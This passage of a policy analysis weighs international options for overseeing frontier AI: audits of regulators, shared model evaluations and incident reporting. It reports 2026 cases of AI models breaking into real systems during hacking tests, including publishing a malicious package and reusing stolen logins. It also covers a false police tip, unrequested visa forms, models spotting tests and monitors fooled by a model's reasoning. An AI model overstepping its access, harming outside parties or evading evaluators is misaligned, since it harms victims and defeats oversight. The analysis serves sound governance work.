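| The ten countries and the EU that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The US and China, perhaps with the other Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All members of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for studying how models work inside |

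Since then, the EU has done more than the institutes' network to set rules for frontier developers. Its AI Act puts special duties on the developers of general-purpose models, who can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the code, that X had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and that Meta had not signed. The 2024 paper noted that many people regard the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, as similar to a national AI institute. In that sense the paper's prediction was partly right, although the AI Office is a regulator and most of the institutes are not.

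Standards are voluntary until a law refers to them, so delays in writing them can hold up the law. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed its rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the original proposal tied the delay to the readiness of European technical standards.

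An inspectorate would not speed up standard-setting. The US standards agency, NIST, judged in 2024 that shared testing methods were ready for standardisation, but that techniques for explaining a model's behaviour first needed further basic research.

### Each regulator checks its own companies

In the simplest arrangement, each regulator examines the companies in its own country and tells other governments what it found. It already has legal authority over those companies, and their secrets stay in the country. Governments that trust one another probably need nothing more.

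Rival countries can't rely on each other's regulators, because a lenient regulator has little reason to admit that it is lenient. They can test a foreign model once it is on sale, but they can't see how the company handled it before then.

A large country can check foreign regulators itself. According to Trager and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) examines whether other countries' aviation authorities meet the standards of ICAO, the UN aviation agency. If an authority falls short, the FAA can bar that country's airlines from the United States. Few other countries have a market big enough to make this threat work.

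### International auditors check the regulators

ICAO's safety audits are the best-developed model. ICAO describes the process on its website, and it runs roughly as follows.

1. The state signs a memorandum of understanding with ICAO and supplies information about its aviation system through an online platform. It also assesses itself against the audit questions, as Poland's Civil Aviation Authority explains.
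2. ICAO uses this information to decide the timing and length of the audit and the size of the team.
3. The auditors work through a standard set of questions in eight areas, including pilot licensing, airworthiness and accident investigation. Slides from a *USOAP CMA Workshop* (2024) give an example: does the regulator ensure that airlines develop training for pilots whose aircraft carry collision-avoidance equipment? The evidence includes samples of airlines' training manuals and records.
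4. The auditors mark each answer satisfactory or not. The state's score is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer.
5. The state writes a plan to correct the failings, and ICAO checks the results later, either on a visit or from documents.
6. If a state lets an airline or airport operate below the minimum requirements and this creates an immediate risk, ICAO declares a "significant safety concern" and gives the details to all its members.

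ICAO (2025) reported that it carried out 36 full audits from 2022 to 2024, and that the average score across all audited states was 67.71% at the end of 2024. States did worst at resolving safety problems (57.14%), followed by surveillance (63.07%) and having qualified technical staff (63.21%). Nine significant safety concerns remained open in six states, including Russia. An independent auditor can evidently publish a finding against a great power, though it can't make that power fix the problem.

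ICAO borrows some of its auditors. Eight countries and the EU's aviation safety agency lent it experts for long periods, and 31 countries lent them for short ones. The audits are therefore partly the work of a network, though an international body signs them. They also depend on the cooperation of the states under audit, which often ask for a postponement. States asked to postpone about 30% of ICAO's separate aviation security audits in the same period. Late requests often left too little time to audit another state instead, so ICAO had to cancel the slot.

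FATF gets independent findings on national money laundering controls through peer reviews by experts from other countries, without a permanent corps of auditors. FATF's *Mutual Evaluations* describes a process that takes up to 18 months. FATF's president picks the assessors from a pool of trained national experts, and the country under review has no say. The assessors spend about four months comparing the country's laws with FATF's 40 recommendations, then choose the highest-risk areas to focus on during a visit. The country has to prove that its system works in practice.

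After hearing the country's comments, the assessors alone decide the draft's text and proposed ratings. FATF's members then discuss the draft at a plenary meeting. The country under review has no vote, and members can overrule the assessors only by consensus, so a few friendly governments can't change the result. Countries must fix their main failings within three years or risk being put on a public list, according to AMLP Forum's *FATF’s fifth round procedures introduce a risk-based, time-sensitive evaluation cycle*. In February 2026, FATF put Kuwait and Papua New Guinea on its grey list of countries with serious deficiencies, Asianet Newsable's *FATF Plenary in Mexico City Declares War on Global Fraud Epidemic* reported.

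An AI body could adopt FATF's rules on choosing assessors and overruling them, but it would need to review regulators more often. FATF has shortened its evaluation cycle from an average of ten years to six, and a regulator's knowledge of frontier models would be badly out of date long before its next review.

### Certification and trade

Trager and colleagues would give such audits commercial consequences. Their proposed International AI Organization would certify a country if its laws contained the international standards and its regulator could enforce them. In one version of the plan, the regulator would license frontier models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 high-end chips. The threshold for models would need regular adjustment as algorithms improved.

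Certified countries could refuse to import goods that embody AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making these restrictions a condition of certification, so that each member would have to write them into its own law. Punishing a violator usually takes collective effort, and each government hopes that another will bear the cost. Under this rule, punishment would be the default, and members would have to act together to avoid it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a key country left, a cascade of others could follow.

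The threat of a trade penalty would be harder to carry out for AI than for aviation. A country that bans a small state's airlines loses little, and it can see when their planes arrive. Software is much harder to stop at a border, and a manufacturer may not know which AI models its suppliers used. Most of the leading models also come from American and Chinese companies, and few governments would cut their own businesses off from either country's AI because an auditor had given that country's regulator a poor rating. The penalty would probably work well against smaller AI producers but badly against the United States and China, which matter most.

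### International staff supervise companies directly

The European Commission is the only body of this kind with serious powers over frontier developers. Its staff work for the EU, not for a member state, and since 2 August 2026 they have been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists their main powers as demanding information, obtaining access to models for evaluation, ordering corrective measures, and fining a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The EU has therefore centralised enforcement for general-purpose models, where there are few companies and expertise is very scarce, and left enforcement for most other AI systems to a network of national authorities.

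The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for a model's weights, its source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts it when evaluating the model. The Commission can ask for the same level of access as the developer's own employees, and can require the company to switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators did. It can appoint outside experts after checking their ties to any developer. In urgent cases, if it has initial evidence of a breach, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

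The Commission must send a company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

The first test came from the summer's break-ins, when an OpenAI agent got into Hugging Face's systems and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. According to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. On 6 December the Commission's position was that it had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies.

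It is too early to judge the results, but the case has already exposed a gap in the law. The AI Act exempts research, and both break-ins happened during testing, so some lawyers doubt that the Commission can act on them. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. An international standard that applied only once a product went on sale would have the same gap, because even the best examiners can enforce only the duties that the law contains.

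The AI Office is also small for the job. Soares reported that it had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, and that the Commission had asked for 38 more.

The EU's example doesn't transfer easily to a global agreement. Its members already had a common parliament, a common court and decades of shared law when they gave the Commission these powers, while the United States and China have none of these in common. The Commission's staff are independent of France and Germany, but Washington doesn't regard them as neutral towards American companies. After the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies.

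### Which checks need independent staff

The four questions give different answers for writing standards, checking regulators and checking companies.

| Question | Writing a standard | Checking a regulator | Checking a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from a false report? | Little: the text is public | Yes: it can hide leniency towards companies at home | Large: an honest report could delay a product |
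| Detectable from outside? | Yes: other experts can read the draft | Rarely, until something goes wrong | Partly: outsiders can test only what the company releases |
| Entry needed? | No | To the regulator's offices and files | To company records and models, and sometimes buildings |
| Better done once? | Yes: companies face one set of rules | Yes: one audit serves every government | Yes, where regulators lack skilled examiners |
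| Body | Network body | Network body with independent auditors | National regulator among allies; international staff between rivals |

The best first use of independent staff is to check national regulators. This addresses regulators' motive to hide their own leniency, and it doesn't require foreign officials to hold a developer's secrets. The auditors could work for an international body, as some of ICAO's do, or come from national agencies under rules like FATF's.

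Having international staff check companies offers more assurance but is much harder to agree on. It makes most sense for an agreement between rival countries, especially if the agreement's limits are strict enough to tempt a government to help its own company cheat.

### An honest regulator without the skills

Suppose a company in a medium-sized country trains a frontier model. The country has adopted the international standards, and its regulator is honest. But none of the regulator's dozen officials has ever tested a model for dangerous abilities.

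A national regulator working alone may lack the experience to question a company's safety tests. For example, a company might report that its model could not help an amateur make a chemical weapon. An experienced examiner would ask how hard the testers had tried to get such help from the model, and whether they had disabled its refusals. Officials who don't know to ask these questions could approve the model in good faith, giving other governments false reassurance.

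An international audit like ICAO's would find the weakness. The regulator would score badly on qualified staff, and other countries could send help. After ICAO audited the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States joined ICAO's staff to train officials on site, according to Trager and colleagues. France, the UK and Singapore provided courses. Such help works, but slowly. ICAO's average score for qualified staff rose by 14.7 percentage points between 2014 and 2024, more than for any other part of the system. The company's model would therefore be on sale long before the regulator learned to examine it.

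The national regulator needs to borrow examiners. The monitoring service that Trager and colleagues propose would supply them, and the state would keep the power to punish companies. The EU has a small version of this arrangement, an AI Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts that national authorities can ask for support with enforcement.

A shared pool of examiners would solve the regulator's shortage of skill and could spare each country from repeating the same work. National AI institutes could supply the examiners through a network body. The examiners would need no treaty right of entry, since the regulator would invite them in under its own law. A company might refuse to show its model to an examiner from a rival country, so the regulator would need a choice of institutes to borrow from. This arrangement would not check a dishonest regulator, because that regulator would never invite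 the examiners.

### Whether audits see anything but paperwork

Critics can fairly object that an auditor who reads a regulator's files learns what the regulator wrote down, not what happens inside a company. FATF ran into this problem when it looked mainly at whether countries had the right laws, and it shifted its focus to results because laws on the books were not enough. ICAO has had a milder version of the problem. According to its *GEUSR recommendation*, an expert group that reviewed its audits found that some audit questions had nothing to do with safety oversight.

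Audits can examine more than paperwork, though. Of the eight elements that ICAO assesses, five cover what a state has set up, such as laws and trained staff, and three cover what it does with them. Two of the three lowest scores for 2022 to 2024 were in the second group, for surveillance and for following up safety problems. ICAO's auditors had noticed that regulators with adequate rules were applying them badly.

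The objection is stronger for AI than for aviation. A badly run airline tends to have delays, near misses and crashes, which give auditors a reason to look harder at its regulator. When a model misbehaves during a company's internal tests, the only evidence may be on the company's own computers, so an AI regulator could keep excellent files and still know very little about the models it oversees.

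Auditors could reduce the problem by choosing a few of the regulator's recent examinations and tracing each one back to the company's own records. They could also watch the regulator's staff examine a model, and ask outside testers to repeat one of the tests. The regulator would use its own legal powers to get them the records, so international staff would not need a right to enter data centres. The auditors should pick the cases themselves, because a regulator would naturally offer its best work. Even then, they would miss any model that a company had never mentioned to its regulator, because it would not appear in the regulator's files.

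## Sharing evaluations of AI models

An evaluation is a set of tasks that testers give to a model, with rules for scoring what it does. Testers can measure a model's abilities, its behaviour, and how hard it is to get past its safeguards. When an auditor asks outside testers to repeat a company's safety evaluation, the result is informative only if both groups measure the same thing in the same way.

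In April 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute published an evaluation of a preview version of Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills. In one task, it became the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. An institute could share five things from a test like this, listed roughly from least to most sensitive.

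- Methods: how the testers set up the task, prompted the model and scored it.
- Test sets: the tasks themselves. If these leak, developers may train on them, and scores then rise without any gain in ability.
- Scores: three out of ten, in this case. A score can embarrass a company or delay a product.
- Details of dangerous capabilities: which steps the model managed, and which prompts got round its refusals. A criminal could reuse both.
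- Access to the model: the chance to use it before release, perhaps with its safeguards off, or even a copy of its weights.

A set of test questions about nerve agents is more dangerous to share than most scores. Canada's AI safety institute argues that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold data on chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber threats, and what they learn about defeating safeguards.

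A score is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured. Suppose a model succeeds at a task 30% of the time. A laboratory that scores single attempts will report 30%. Another that gives the model ten tries and counts any success will report about 97%, because the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Both reports are honest, but a minister comparing them would think the laboratories had tested different models.

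### The network of national institutes

NAAIMES exists largely to solve this problem. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. They set it up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, its work builds on a statement of intent from the Seoul summit of 21 May 2024.

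By mid-2025 the British and American institutes had both dropped the word "safety" from their names, but *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2025) reported that a proposal to rename the network had failed because some members objected. The members adopted the present name after meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and the UK government announced that Britain would coordinate the network. The new name describes a narrower job, and governments can agree on how to measure AI even when they disagree about how strictly to regulate it.

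The network's joint testing exercises began with a pilot in November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, ability in several languages, and whether it invented facts when working from a text. Early in 2025, Singapore's institute led tests of two more models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages, including English, Mandarin Chinese, Kiswahili and Telugu. The testers used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about subjects such as privacy and violent crime, and had both people and an AI model grade the answers. The safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, and the AI grader sometimes disagreed with the human graders.

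A third exercise, in July 2025, covered AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led those on cybersecurity. The participants cared more about finding problems in their methods than about how the models scored.

Anyone can download the three models used in the first two exercises, so no laboratory needed a company's permission and any member could repeat another's work. The exercises are therefore good evidence that national institutes can develop methods together, but much weaker evidence that an institute would tell foreign governments something damaging about an unreleased model from its own country.

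In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and completed its first guidance on best practice. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is written for independent testers. It recommends scoring every model by the same criteria, but allows different prompts for different models when the aim is to find each model's best performance. It advises testers to adjust their prompts on one set of tasks and take the final score from another, since otherwise they may be fitting the prompts to the test. It also advises them to keep full logs and record the model's version, its settings and the company that hosted it.

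The guidance covers only tests that a computer can grade, and mostly tests of ability. It leaves out attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents, measures of how a model tends to behave, and studies of whether a model helps people do something harmful. These omissions include much of what governments worry about, and most tests like the 32-step attack. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists agents as the next priority.

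China is the most important non-member. Brookings describes a Chinese ambition to create alternative institutions for governing AI. Members can test Chinese models whose weights are public, but they have no Chinese partner to compare results with and cannot see what Chinese companies have not yet released. India, Brazil and Russia are not members either. Some countries take part only through the EU. In *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2026), the Dutch members of parliament Oualhadj and El Boujdaini complained that the Netherlands has no institute of its own and so cannot test the models its economy depends on.

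The network's members also represent their own governments. NIST (2026), the parent agency of the American institute, promised that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. That is normal for a national agency, but it won't reassure rival governments.

### How chemical regulators accept foreign tests

Chemical regulators have dealt with a similar problem. If every country insists on its own safety tests, a company selling a pesticide in ten countries may have to repeat the same study ten times. The OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981) requires member countries to accept each other's test data if the laboratory followed common rules.

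1. Common methods. The OECD publishes more than 160 test guidelines and amends them almost every year.
2. Common laboratory rules, known as Good Laboratory Practice. Each study has one director who is responsible for it, a written plan and raw data that the laboratory must keep. Staff who take no part in the study check that it follows the rules.
3. National inspection. Each country's monitoring programme inspects its laboratories periodically and recognises those that comply.
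4. Peer checks of the inspectors. The OECD organises on-site evaluations of every national programme, as *Good Laboratory Practice and Compliance Monitoring* explains.

Countries outside the OECD can join as full participants. All participating countries promise to accept the data, but each interprets the data for itself, so one country can ban a chemical that another allows on the basis of the same study. The OECD estimated in 2019 that the system saves governments and companies more than €309 million a year.

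National staff do nearly all of this work, so mutual acceptance is a job for a network body. Mutual acceptance works even though the manufacturer often commissions the study and wants a good result. The laboratory has to keep records that an inspector can read, the inspector has to satisfy foreign colleagues, and a regulator who still has doubts can usually obtain the chemical and repeat the test.

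### What an AI version would require

NAAIMES has started on the first layer, common methods, but only for the simplest tests. Its advice on logs and settings could grow into laboratory rules. Inspection is harder to arrange, because the main government laboratory in most member countries is the national AI institute, which can't credibly inspect itself. Another domestic agency could inspect it, or the institutes could inspect one another. Governments would then need to promise to accept the results. None has yet done so through the network.

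It is also harder for two laboratories to be sure that they have tested the same AI model than the same chemical. Companies that host models sometimes compress them to save money or limit how much text they can handle at once, and the network's guidance warns that the same underlying model can have materially different abilities depending on the host. Testers could ask the developer for a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. But unless they can check the fingerprint against the copy that is answering their questions, they are relying on the developer's word.

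A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. The guidance calls for testers to report any sign of this, but notes that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Evaluation results also go out of date. An evaluation shows only what testers could get a model to do with the prompts and tools they had, and better tools may get more out of the same model six months later. A finding that a model can do something dangerous will remain valid, but a finding that it can't should have an expiry date, after which other countries would no longer have to accept it.

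A sensible first agreement among the ten members would cover automated tests of released models. Sharing these results would help the smaller institutes most, since they could then spend their time on tests that nobody else had done. France's institute has advised evaluators with few resources to start by asking which decision a test will inform, and to run quick tests before thorough ones. It would help these evaluators to know that a foreign colleague had already run the quick ones.

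### When the host government cuts off access

Mutual acceptance of evaluations assumes that someone trustworthy can test the model. In 2026 the US government showed that it could easily prevent such testing.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones quickly enough, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It thought the danger minor because the technique had found only a few simple software flaws that were already known. The British institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before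 the launch.

Britain asked for an exemption but did not get one. Aerdts (2026), the Dutch state secretary for economic affairs, told parliament that the Netherlands had no advance warning. Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June Commerce allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a small group of approved cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

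After the June order, which was aimed at users in general, the next dispute was about testers. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the British institute. According to The Next Web, the Financial Times said that this was a first for a major model and that comparable American organisations did get access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that later that month the White House asked both companies to keep their newest models from British testers until American officials had tested them. American officials wanted to make sure that US systems were secure first, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

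That motive is reasonable, since a model that finds security flaws might find them in American government computers, and a short delay would allow time to fix them. But even a few weeks' delay can defeat the purpose of testing a model before its release.

Washington dropped the request in October. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was "very confident" that testing would continue, but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Britain coordinates NAAIMES, and its institute is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, so if Britain can lose access, any other member can too.

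Governments could reduce the risk by agreeing on access in advance. Researchers at the University of Surrey recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access instead of leaving them to commercial contracts. These guarantees could exempt named institutes from export controls and limit any American review to, say, two weeks. The European Commission can demand access to models on the EU market, but elsewhere foreign testers mostly depend on an invitation.

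### Which parts suit a network

The four-question test gives a different answer depending on what governments want to share.

| What governments share | Gain from a false report? | Detectable from outside? | Entry needed? | Better done once? | Body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and test sets | Little | Yes: others can try them | No | Yes | Network body |
| Scores for released models | Some | Yes: others can repeat the test | No | Yes | Network body, with mutual acceptance |
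| Results for a country's own leading company before release | Large: the company's lead may depend on them | Rarely | To the model, often with its safeguards off | Yes | Foreign testers among allies; independent staff between rivals |

Among allies, testing by a foreign institute provides some of the independence that the last row calls for. In August 2026 the British institute caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in its laboratory, and it had less reason than an American agency to keep quiet. But a foreign institute isn't fully independent, because it may hesitate to criticise a company's current model harshly if it needs access to the next one. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex has argued that a tester that relies on companies to volunteer "has no teeth".

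An international inspectorate could still be denied access. The United States could order a company to lock out international staff as easily as it locked out everyone else in June. But this would break a treaty, and the other parties could respond to it as a breach. In September, neither Britain nor the United States cited an agreement that the White House had broken, so the British could only lobby. Whether this advantage is worth the trouble of a treaty depends on how much the parties would lose if the treaty collapsed.

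### A shared testing facility

A shared testing facility would be a middle course. Several governments would pay for one secure site with its own computers. Developers would load a model there before release, testers on loan from the national institutes would work on it together, and only the agreed findings would leave the site.

If institutes test a model jointly instead of each receiving it in turn, the developer has only one copy to protect, the most dangerous test sets stay in one place, and the testers all know they are working on the same model. A finding signed by testers from six countries is also harder to dismiss as a favour to a national champion. Countries such as the Netherlands could take part by sending two or three people, without building an institute.

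The site would be a tempting target for spies, however, because it would hold unreleased models from competing companies. Developers might prefer to keep the weights on their own computers and let testers connect remotely, but the testers would then again have to trust the developer's claim about which model they were testing.

American export controls could restrict the facility wherever it was built. If the site were abroad, Washington could forbid companies to send models there. If it were in the United States, the controls could still apply to its foreign testers. The June order covered foreign nationals inside the country, because American law can treat showing them controlled technology as an export. The facility would therefore need a standing licence for its staff, agreed before construction. Even with a licence, it would have no right to enter a company's premises, so it could test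 only the models that companies chose to bring or that national law required them to bring.

China and the United States are unlikely to bring their unreleased models to a shared testing site. They could start with models whose weights are already public, which Chinese and American testers could examine side by side without either government revealing secrets. If the two teams regularly reached the same results, each government would know that the other's testers were competent, but not whether they would report honestly on a model that only they had tested.

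## Reporting incidents

Some of the most serious AI incidents of 2026 happened during evaluations. Companies were testing how well their models could hack into simulated networks, and the models broke into real ones. Other governments could learn of this only if somebody reported it.

Incident reporting has six stages. A company detects an incident and notifies a national authority, and together they classify it by type and severity. The authority shares the report abroad, the incident is investigated, and the lessons are published.

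### One incident through the six stages

In one of the break-ins, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 was trying to get into a made-up company's network and published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library where programmers download code. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the package was online for about an hour and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used the login details it stole there to get further into that company's systems.

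The incidents went undetected for weeks or months. The test machines were supposed to be offline, and neither Anthropic nor the firm running the test had noticed that they were connected to the internet. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and by the next day it had found this incident and two others. The search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a fourth break-in, from January, because it left out some runs with internet access. Anthropic found that one in August while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluator. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. Better monitoring may not solve the problem by itself. Anthropic tried new monitors that read a model's reasoning, but they missed the PyPI case because they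 also accepted Claude's argument that it was in a simulation.

On 27 July Anthropic contacted the testing firm and the three affected organisations. By 30 July it had reached two of the three, neither of which had noticed anything. Anthropic's post of 30 July mentions no report to a government. Where no law requires such a report, a national authority may learn of an incident from the news.

Anthropic changed its classification of the incidents within six weeks. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because Claude had been wrongly told in the prompt that it was offline. In September it concluded that its models had explained away good evidence that the internet was real and had acted recklessly. An authority that had filed the case in July as a faulty test set-up would have sent other countries the wrong warning, so any international record has to allow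 for corrections.

Anthropic informed other countries through a public post. A post is fast and reaches everyone, but it leaves out names and technical details. A foreign security team would need those to protect a particular victim, so they have to be shared through a confidential channel.

Anthropic investigated first, then signed an agreement giving METR access to its transcripts and staff for eight weeks, which can be extended only if both agree. METR is independent of Anthropic, but its access depends on a contract with the company it is investigating.

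Anthropic publicly advised other developers to search their own records. CP24's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported that Meta said on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company after a testing partner's error gave the model internet access. In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express. If Anthropic had detected and disclosed its January break-in at the time, other developers could have checked their test set-ups months earlier.

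### Where the two months went

One incident involved a false tip to the police rather than hacking. On 18 July another Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police site for tips about unsolved murders. It filled in the form, posing as someone who might know about a killing. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reported that the police criticised the company for taking two months to tell them, though it had actually taken 81 days.

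Anthropic had also told the US State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The department had not processed any of them.

| Anthropic incident | Happened | Company found it | Affected party told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three break-ins during hacking tests | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
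| Fourth break-in | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| False police tip | 18 July | Late September | 7 October | 9 October |
| Visa applications | May and August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |

Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew that anything had happened. Once it knew, it told the people affected within days in July and within about two weeks in the autumn. A rule requiring companies to report within three days of discovery would have shortened Philadelphia's wait of nearly twelve weeks by about a week.

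Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that the company briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved. It does not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are fair reasons to leave names out of a public report, but not out of a confidential report to a regulator.

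A national institute that runs its own tests can report what it finds without waiting for the developer. The UK AI Security Institute did so on 4 August, when it disclosed unauthorised actions that Mythos 5 took during the institute's tests, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged.

### What the law requires

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice sets the deadline for a first report at two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The Act's research exemption may mean that developers don't have to report break-ins during testing.

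California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. Most of the incidents the act covers involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The false tip and the visa forms clearly fall outside this definition, and the break-ins probably do too. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours rather than 15 days.

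The US federal government relied on voluntary arrangements until 9 October, when the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said that companies must disclose incidents immediately and that this was "not optional". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called the announcement a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies. But the task force did not say what would happen to a company that failed to disclose an incident.

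The American companies' disclosures in 2026 seem to have been largely voluntary. International commitments are voluntary too, including the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), in which nine governments and nine companies pledged to share information about serious incidents.

### Four older reporting systems

Nuclear power, public health, aviation and computer security all have established ways of reporting trouble across borders.

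| System | Who must report | How fast | Can the centre act on unofficial sources? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (1986) | The state responsible for the plant, to affected states and the IAEA | "Forthwith" | The treaty gives it no such power |
| International Health Regulations (2005) | The state where the outbreak is, to the World Health Organization (WHO) | Within 24 hours of assessing the event | Yes: WHO can ask the state to confirm a report |
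| Civil aviation accident investigation | The state where the crash happened, to the states that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft, and usually ICAO | With minimum delay; preliminary report within 30 days | Not routinely, though ICAO's Council can order an inquiry |
| FIRST (1990) | Nobody: security teams share by choice | No deadline | It can pass on anything, but can't demand an answer |

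Governments wrote the 1986 Convention after the Soviet Union said nothing about Chernobyl until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. Its weakness is that it relies on the responsible state to report the accident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium in the air. The IAEA asked governments about it, and none admitted to a release, although scientists later traced the ruthenium to the southern Urals in Russia. The Convention would have helped even less with the AI incidents of 2026, which released nothing into the air for neighbouring countries to measure.

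The International Health Regulations deal better with governments that fail to report. WHO can act on a news story or a doctor's message, but it must first ask the government concerned, which has 24 hours to give an initial reply. If the government refuses WHO's help and the danger is great enough, WHO can tell other countries what it knows. On 1 January 2020 WHO asked China about reports of pneumonia in Wuhan, and China answered on 3 January. The answer was late and incomplete, but WHO did not have to wait for China to report before asking.

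An AI office with this power could have used OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July to ask every government with a frontier developer whether its companies had searched their test records. Anthropic thought to search its records without being asked, but other companies might have found their incidents sooner if asked.

Aviation's strength is how it investigates accidents. The state where the crash happened leads the inquiry, the countries that designed and built the aircraft can send their own experts, and the only aim is to prevent another accident. Anthropic's change of mind between July and September shows why a company shouldn't be the only one to explain its own accident. The aviation rules would need some adapting for AI, because a model can run in one country and do damage in another. The developer's country could lead the inquiry, and the victim's country could take part. Even the aviation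 system fails when the lead state doesn't publish its findings. Three years after a China Eastern airliner crashed in 2022, killing 132 people, China had still not published a final report.

Computer security has the most useful model for everyday incident reporting. After the Morris worm disrupted much of the early internet in 1988, organisations set up their own response teams, and in 1990 the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) began to connect them. *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) argues that AI should follow this example by building and linking expertise in many countries, without one central authority. The argument works well for warnings that everyone wants to receive, such as a new trick for getting past a model's safeguards. But as Komaitis acknowledges, AI is far more concentrated than the internet. Unlike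 a worm, which thousands of networks can notice, an incident inside a laboratory may be known to only one company.

### A network, and a small unit for silence

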